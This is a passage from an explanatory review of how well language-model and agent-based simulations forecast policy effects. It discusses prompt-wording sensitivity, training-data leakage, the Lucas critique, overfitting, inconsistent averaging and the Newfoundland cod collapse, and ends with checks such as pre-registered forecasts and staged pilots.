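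Too little variation among simulated agents causes large errors when a rule affects only people at the extremes. Suppose the most that drivers would pay to enter a city follows a bell curve with an average of $10 and a standard deviation of $4. About 67 in every 1,000 drivers would then pay a $16 toll. If the simulated drivers have the right average but half the spread, only about one in 1,000 would pay it, and the revenue forecast would be far too low.

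### Sensitivity to wording

For three of the four models that Batistoni and colleagues trained on related studies, the text describing the treatment accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the variation in predictions. Among real participants, the treatment accounted for 0.2 percent of the variation in who got vaccinated. The language of the prompt also affects the results. When the Hong Kong team gave the same model a small set of purchase scenarios with identical finances, a higher limit raised spending by 17,148 yuan if the scenarios were in English and by 1,194 yuan if they were in Chinese.

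In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) systematically tested how wording affects simulated behaviour. They added one sentence to every agent's profile stating a behavioural rule, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, and compared the result with an otherwise identical simulation. For a game about contributing to a common fund, they repeated this comparison in 268 configurations, covering four models and many phrasings. Different ways of expressing the dislike of inequality could push contributions in opposite directions, and moving the same sentence elsewhere in the profile could change its effect. However, the ranking of rules whose effects clearly differed was very stable. A practical response is to treat wording as a source of error and run many versions of a prompt, because repeating one version doesn't show how much the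 results depend on its wording.

### When the model already knows the result

A language model's training text may include reports of how a past policy turned out, a problem known as leakage. A model asked today how many British workers would leave a workplace pension after automatic enrolment could answer "about a tenth" because the figure was in its training text. Its agents would then be more accurate than the government's surveys, but their accuracy would not be evidence of forecasting skill. Leakage breaks Tesfatsion's requirement that an agent should have only the information a real participant would have.

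Even when researchers split their data by date, the language model may have seen the test period in its training data. Koaik and colleagues kept their test period separate when they fitted their lines, but they put the real date in every prompt and used a model that Google released years after the events.

Peng and colleagues found a sign of leakage when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option already selected. The twins showed the effect strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a new one testing the same effect. In the vaccination study, GPT-4o's forecast for the Swedish payment was closer to the published estimate than to the effect among the participants it was predicting.

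Researchers have tried several checks:

- They ask the model directly. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was close to the original. This is weak reassurance, because a model may be influenced by a result it cannot recite.
- They see whether the model can complete the original text. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) did this with the headlines used in online experiments and found little evidence of memorisation.
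- They search the training data, which is possible only when the developer has published it. The Swedish trial appears in the data of OLMo 2, an open model, yet OLMo 2 did not reproduce its result. The Ghanaian trial does not appear.
- They change the label or plant a result. Li and colleagues moved the Chinese reform from 2018 to 2031, and their two larger models made the same choices. When they added real statistics about what happened later, one of those models changed 57 of 128 spending choices and the other 38.

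The last check shows how far a leaked result could move the agents, but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show what the training data contained. The strongest safeguard is to test the agents on a rule whose outcome was unknown when the model's training data ended, and to record the forecast before the outcome is known. Suitable cases can be hard to find. The study of clinical trials found no usable trials after the cut-off for its largest model. Ireland's new pension scheme could serve as a test for models trained before the summer of 2026.

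### Exploring or predicting

Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that the field is judging language-model simulations for policy by the wrong standard. Users of older agent-based models changed settings, ran batches and compared the results, and so learned which conditions mattered. With language-model agents, every exchange is a question followed by an answer, and users start to treat the whole simulation as a way to predict the future. Chen thinks that accuracy cannot solve this problem, because people often disagree about what a policy problem is, and nobody can know the right answer in advance. Chen would instead judge such a tool by whether it raised considerations the user had not thought of, and whether changing the conditions made a meaningful difference.

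*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) already lets planners step into a running simulation, change something and compare the branches that follow. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a year spent with a university's emergency-preparedness team, simulating a large campus gathering with a population that grew to 13,000 agents. The work influenced volunteer training and evacuation plans without requiring anyone to trust a forecast.

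The case for prediction starts with the decisions officials face. New York had to choose between a $9 and a $15 toll, and its transport authority had to know roughly what each would raise. Within a year, officials could answer one of those questions from traffic counts. Exploration also depends on prediction more than Chen allows. If changing a condition makes a "meaningful difference" only because the new prompt is worded differently, the user has learned only about the prompt. People can check a forecast against the outcome, but a tool that only offers ideas can mislead them for years without anyone noticing. Chen concedes that exploring can produce false confidence as easily as real insight.

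Researchers can also make a model's predictions safer to use by combining them with a small amount of human data. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of a large group will get vaccinated. It also predicts 60 percent for a small sample of real people, of whom 50 percent did. The researcher subtracts the ten-point error and reports 50 percent for the large group. With this correction, a bad model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Batistoni and colleagues tried this in Sweden, it improved precision as much as adding up to 15 percent more participants, or about 250 people. An ordinary regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did nearly as well. In Ghana the models brought no measurable improvement, but choosing the same number of people from many more villages would have cut the uncertainty by 31 to 41 percent.

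## Why a simulation that fits the past can fail on a new rule

The language models trained on a pilot of each vaccination trial closely predicted the share of people who got vaccinated, but not how much a cash payment changed that share. Older kinds of simulation can fail in the same way. Most data come from the old rule, so a close fit to them is weak evidence that a simulation will be accurate under a new one.

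### Habits formed under the old rule

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised how governments used large statistical models of the economy. These models were built from estimates of people's habits, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. But people choose their habits to suit their circumstances, including government policy. When the policy changes, the habits change too, and a model that holds them fixed gets the effects wrong. Lucas accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but he argued that this was no evidence of how they would perform on a new policy.

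One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Suppose a machine costs $100, a company pays 14 percent a year for the money it invests, and a year-old machine sells for 85 percent of the price of a new one. Using the machine for a year costs 114 − 85 = $29. The government then introduces a credit worth 10 percent of the purchase price.

If companies think the credit is permanent, they expect a new machine to cost $90 next year and the old one to sell for $76.50. A year's use then costs $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, which is $2.90 less than without the credit. If they think the credit will end after this year, they expect to sell the old machine for $85, so a year's use costs $17.60 and the saving is $11.40. The temporary credit gives companies about four times as much reason to buy now.

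The standard forecasting method treated every investment tax credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, and found that switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as that method implied. The ratio is above four because companies also hold back investment in the other years, hoping for a credit. He said the ratio would probably be smaller if companies took longer than a year to adjust.

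Agent-based models whose agents follow fixed rules have the same problem. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known housing market model whose builders had to redefine the agents' behaviour after regulations changed. The usual answer is to give agents goals instead of habits and let them learn what to do, as in the AI Economist. In ADAGE, each agent's decision rule also takes the current policy as an input, so a simulated household can respond to a new tax rate without further training. A simulated government that learned alongside such households found taxes that raised total well-being above the no-tax level. That result does not show whether real households would respond the same way.

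Letting agents learn leaves fewer fixed assumptions, but the modeller still decides what the agents want, what they can do and how they learn. The Uneasy Money blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) makes a similar objection to the models that Lucas's followers built on tastes and technology. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that habits can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a jump in food or energy prices. The generators in Bower and Bunn's electricity model did learn, but later events did not support the model's forecast of higher prices under the new rules.

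*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that the critique applies less to language-model agents because they can reason about a changed situation. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) offers some support, since its forecasts of infections and unemployment during the COVID-19 pandemic had smaller errors when the simulated people could adapt in this way. However, a language model learns from text that people wrote under the old rules, so it may have learned the old habits too.

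Another defence is that people may not notice a small change for a long time. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on this argument, while accepting that the critique applies to its own method. The argument may hold for a slight change in interest rates, but hardly for a new electricity market that the whole industry had discussed for years. Lucas thought the effects of openly announced rules were easier to forecast, because the public and the forecaster then understand the policy in the same way. Most of the institutions simulated in earlier sections were openly announced. The remaining difficulty is that nobody has yet lived under the new rule.

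### Two models that fit equally well

Very different models can produce the same output, which modellers call equifinality. Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, give this as one reason why simulations can hardly prove a theory. Marks (2012) explains in *Analysis and Synthesis* that reproducing a pattern shows a simulation's assumptions are sufficient to produce it, but not that they are necessary.

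Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers and a voluntary savings scheme. Workers have to fill in a form to join, and 300 have done so. In model A, everyone does what they want, and 300 workers want to save. In model B, 600 want to save, but half of all workers never fill in forms.

| Rule | Members in model A | Members in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers fill in a form to join (the current rule) | 300 | 300 |
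| The firm enrols everyone, and a form is needed to leave | 300 | 800 |
| Nobody can start a new year at the firm without answering yes or no | 300 | 600 |

Under the second rule, 400 workers in model B do not want to save, but only 200 of them fill in the form to leave. Ten more years of records under the current rule would fit both models equally well. A designer can tell the models apart only where their predictions differ, and asking the workers in one department to choose yes or no would be enough. Britain's forecast of pension opt-outs resembled model A, but the actual result was closer to model B.

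Marks points out that a forecaster needs only one model that works, even if other models would work too. This holds as long as the rules stay the same, and here both models correctly forecast next year's membership. Evidence can also rule out competing models, but social data seldom leave as few possibilities as there were for the structure of DNA. Marks explains that when James Watson and Francis Crick found that structure by building physical models, other people's experiments had already left few possible structures.

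### Adjustable settings and the choice of target

Agent-based models need many small assumptions, and each gives the modeller another chance to improve the fit by luck. Suppose a modeller faces five choices with two defensible options each, which gives 32 versions of the model. If each version has an independent one-in-ten chance of matching the historical record by accident, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97 percent, so a match found this way is very weak evidence for the model. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* similarly explains that economists distrust simulation because the researcher programs the agents and then judges what they do.

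Some settings change which policy does best in a simulation. Richards and colleagues simulated societies of 20 players who trade with and steal from one another, and searched for the best government. When all the players started with equal wealth, the governments that did best on equality, average wealth or a balance of the two held between 0 and 3 percent of society's wealth. When four players were organised thieves, the best governments held between 27 and 30.5 percent.

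The modeller also chooses which data to match. In the Stockholm example, the bridge can carry 100 cars a minute. If the modeller tunes a simple model to the average traffic over the day, it may have only 80 cars a minute arriving in the morning peak, so no queue forms and a toll seems pointless. If the modeller tunes it to the peak, a modest toll removes the whole queue.

Better data on individuals leave less room for such choices. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) describes a model of an epidemic and its economic effects that used records of people's movements, so its builders did not have to guess how people commute or take children to school. Silberman, Tomlinson and Torrance (2019), in *Agent-based Modelling and Participatory Simulation*, recommend checking both the agents' rules and the overall pattern they produce. People can also play some of the agents, which reveals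 behaviour the programmer did not expect.

Marks suggests that a modeller studying conditions that have never occurred might prefer a model that reproduces everything in the record and also some things that never happened, rather than one that matches the record exactly.

### Designs that exploit the simulator's errors

A program that tries many designs and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to pick a design whose simulated score is too high. Suppose 100 tax schedules are all equally good, with a true score of 50, and the simulated score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 62.5 on average, so the winning schedule will look about 25 percent better than it is. With 10,000 schedules, the winner would look almost 40 percent better.

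Scoring the winner again with new random numbers removes this kind of error, but not errors that the simulator repeats in every run. If simulated workers cannot move abroad, the search will favour tax rates that would drive real workers abroad, and those rates will score well in every rerun. A different model or a trial with people can expose such a flaw. This kind of flaw may explain why the AI Economist's learned tax lost its lead over the Saez formula on equality times total income when people played the game, although the game had also changed.

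Even an accurate simulator can mislead if the score used to choose a policy leaves out something important. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using agent-based simulation to inform policy*, ran a simulated sea in which plants and many species of fish had evolved together. They saved one state of this ecology and restarted the simulation from it 20 times for each level of fishing. The average catch was highest at 50 fish per time step, so an optimiser that maximised only the average catch would choose 50. But at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one run.

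The number of fish rose and fell chaotically even without fishing, and heavier fishing made it more likely that a low point would end in extinction. Whether the boats fished evenly or emptied one area at a time made little difference to the number of surviving species at 20 fish per step, but a clear difference at 40. Edmonds and ní Aodha do not claim that any real sea works like this.

### When the averaging method changes the winner

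Suppose one policy produces a well-being of 6 in each of four years, and another produces 2, 4, 6 and 9. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5.25, but the second has the higher final value. If the search program picks the policy with the highest final value and the report judges policies by their average, the report will recommend the second policy even though the first is better on average.

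A study can average its results inconsistently by accident, because programmers often write separate code to search for good policies, compare the finalists and calculate the uncertainty. In *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026) found that inconsistent averaging changed the recommended policy in 83 percent of 300 searches in a simple ecological model. Running more simulations would not have fixed this, because in a related experiment the mismatch between measures mattered about four times as much as random noise.

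They also inspected the code of EpidemiOptim, a published program that searches for epidemic-control policies, and found that it evaluates policies in three ways. In a simplified copy of its structure, the choice of policy differed between the first and last stages in 64.2 percent of 500 searches. But the chosen policies were fairly similar in practice. Nearly all of them imposed close to the maximum restrictions, and they differed mainly in the infection level that triggered the restrictions, by an average of 0.44 percentage points on a scale from 1 to 10.

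The policy published in a study of lake pollution met targets for both economic benefit and reliability in 40 percent of 1,000 scenarios, and a policy chosen by one consistent rule met them in 55 percent. This comparison is also hard to interpret because the two selections partly reflect different priorities. The published policy scored 1.00 on reliability, and the other scored 0.90.

The problem does not always arise. In a model of firms where both measures ranked the policies almost identically, the recommendation did not change in any of 300 searches. The risk is greatest when outcomes rise and fall over time. Zhang and colleagues propose that every part of the program call the same code to calculate the outcome, which added about 3 percent to the running time. This makes the measure consistent, but the designer still has to choose the right measure.

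### Reforms that coincide with other changes

A forecast can also be impossible to score. Suppose a simulation predicts that a charge for rubbish collection will cut a town's waste by 10 percent. Waste falls by 12 percent, but a factory closed in the same month and could account for up to 10 points of the fall. The charge could therefore have cut waste by anywhere from 2 to 12 percent, so the forecast could be right or five times too high. The new electricity market in England had this problem, because power companies were selling plants at about the same time.

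*Computational Modelling of Public Policy* (Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues, 2018) suggests running the model with and without the policy and comparing both results with what happened. CECAN's *Agent based modelling for evaluation* also recommends agent-based models for cases where a policy's effect is hard to separate from other influences. Comparing the runs helps generate explanations, but it cannot measure the accuracy of the model's forecast, because the run without the policy is as uncertain as the forecast.

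A conditional forecast is better. The team publishes the code before the reform and reruns it afterwards with the real values of everything it did not try to predict, such as fuel prices or which companies own the plants. Any remaining error comes from the model or from changes it leaves out. The team can also forecast something that other changes would not affect. Few outside events would make drivers bunch up in the hour before a toll begins, as they did in New York.

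### The Newfoundland cod

Edmonds and ní Aodha describe a case in which models contributed to a disaster. On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, banned cod fishing off the north-east coast of Newfoundland and Labrador, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. Through much of the 1980s, the government's mathematical models had indicated that the stock was growing, and investment in the fishery had continued. Inshore fishermen repeatedly warned that the cod were in trouble, but official inquiries relied on the models.

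In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the stock by as much as a factor of two. To see the effect of such an error, suppose a stock of 100 grows by a quarter each year after fishing, and the government allows a catch of 20 percent of the estimated stock. If the estimate is correct, the fleet takes 20, and the remaining 80 grow back to 100. If the estimate is twice the true number, the fleet takes 40, and the remaining 60 grow back to only 75. If the error continues for four years, less than a third of the stock is left.

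An independent review in 1990 found that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and relied on short, unreliable data series. Edmonds and ní Aodha also cite the sociologist Alan Finlayson, who argues that scientists and officials were so committed to the idea of a recovering cod stock that they read it into their models. In *A fish tale that slams science*, van Baar adds that ecological models rarely include the damage that trawl nets do to the rough seabed where young cod hide.

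The models were not the only cause. In *Tensions in the communication of science advice*, Hutchings (2022) recalls that politics and other vested interests influenced how people explained the collapse in 1992. Canada kept modelling, and in 2025 its fisheries department published Regular's *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*.

These were not agent-based models, but Edmonds and ní Aodha use the case as a warning about them, because agent-based models contain more assumptions and look more lifelike, which makes them easier to mistake for reality. Part of the lesson is that the fishermen's observations were right but carried less weight because the fishermen had no model.

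### Checks before and after enactment

A modeller can start by describing the model completely. Modellers proposed a standard format for this, called ODD (overview, design concepts, details), in 2006 and revised it in 2010 and 2020 (Furtado, 2023, *Simulation Modeling as a Policy Tool*). A full description lets another team rebuild the model and compare results, which Marks calls "docking". The two versions may give identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable results, or only the same general relationships. Comparing them helps people find mistakes, but there is little evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that existing documentation guidelines do not require every part of a study to measure the outcome in the same way.

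Recording the forecast before the rule takes effect prevents the modeller from choosing later what counts as success. The record should state the measure, the range and the date, along with a simple rival forecast, such as no change. Nasdaq's modellers gave a very wide range for trading volume and then helped score their own forecasts. Britain's pension department and New York's transport authority published specific figures in advance, so outsiders could see how far off the forecasts were. Neither body used an agent-based model, and publishing the figures made the forecasts easier to score, which doesn't mean it made them more accurate.

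Back-testing means fitting a model to data from before a past reform and then forecasting that reform. One successful back-test is not enough. The Nasdaq model by Loistl and colleagues reproduced the effect of the 1997 tick cut but badly underestimated the effect of the 2001 cut. The past reform should also involve the same kind of behaviour as the new one. In the savings example, a past change in the form's wording would be weak evidence of what workers do when they are already members.

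Running several rival models shows how much a forecast depends on its assumptions. Furtado cites evidence that different models can complement one another. The firm can use the gap between 300 and 800 members to see what it needs to find out. Agreement between models is less informative if they share a flaw. New York's official traffic model and Stockholm's both left out queues, so matching forecasts from them would not have been independent evidence about speeds.

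A staged pilot tests the rule on real people. Pilots cost money, and Gilbert and colleagues warn that the results may not apply elsewhere and often show whether a policy worked without showing why. The results of a small pilot can also be far off, as in the Ghanaian vaccination trial. But introducing a rule in stages creates a comparison group, as when some New York stocks switched to decimal prices before others. It also lets the modeller fit the agents to the first stage, record a forecast for the second and correct the model before the third. Of these checks, this sequence gives the most direct evidence about a new rule, because it tests the model on behaviour under that rule.

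### Understanding rather than numbers

Gilbert and colleagues, who have built models for several governments, think the main benefit of modelling is often a better understanding of the problem. They think exact forecasts are rarely possible because chance, past events and outside shocks affect how societies develop. A model can more often show the direction of a change, or that some goal is out of reach under the model's assumptions.

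One example is a simple model that was not agent-based. After an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, the British government stopped farmers from moving livestock off a farm for 20 days after any animal arrived. Modellers worked with vets, farmers and officials, partly because the government had little data on animal movements. They found that how quickly the disease was detected affected the size of an outbreak much more than the length of the ban did. The government cut the ban to six days in return for commitments from the industry. In another project, an agent-based model of companies that take water from rivers showed that a planned reform would have unwelcome side effects, and officials changed the reform's design.

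Gilbert and colleagues are judging their own projects, and much of their evidence is that the people involved accepted the results, which does not show that the models were right. The foot-and-mouth decision also depended on a prediction, if only about which factor mattered more. If detection had mattered less than the model implied, the shorter ban would have been a mistake, even if everyone understood the model well.

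Officials also need numbers for some decisions. *Six challenges in modelling*, which discusses epidemics, notes that policy-makers often want a single clear figure and that modellers can feel more comfortable with one best scenario than with several poorly supported ones. It asks modellers to distinguish scenarios, which describe what could happen under stated conditions, from predictions, which are their best guess of what will happen.

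Edmonds and ní Aodha go further than Gilbert and colleagues. Edmonds knows of no case in which an agent-based model has made reliable predictions, and he and ní Aodha would use such models to look for ways a policy could go wrong. His judgement may be too harsh for small games, since DeepMind's virtual players correctly identified which rival rule real players would like best. But a list of possible failures can be useful even when nobody knows how likely they are. Edmonds and ní Aodha suggest using the simulation to decide what officials should measure to notice trouble early. In the simulated sea, the warning sign would be a fall in the total number of fish towards the level from which they did not recover. This also makes the model testable, because the warning should appear before the collapse.
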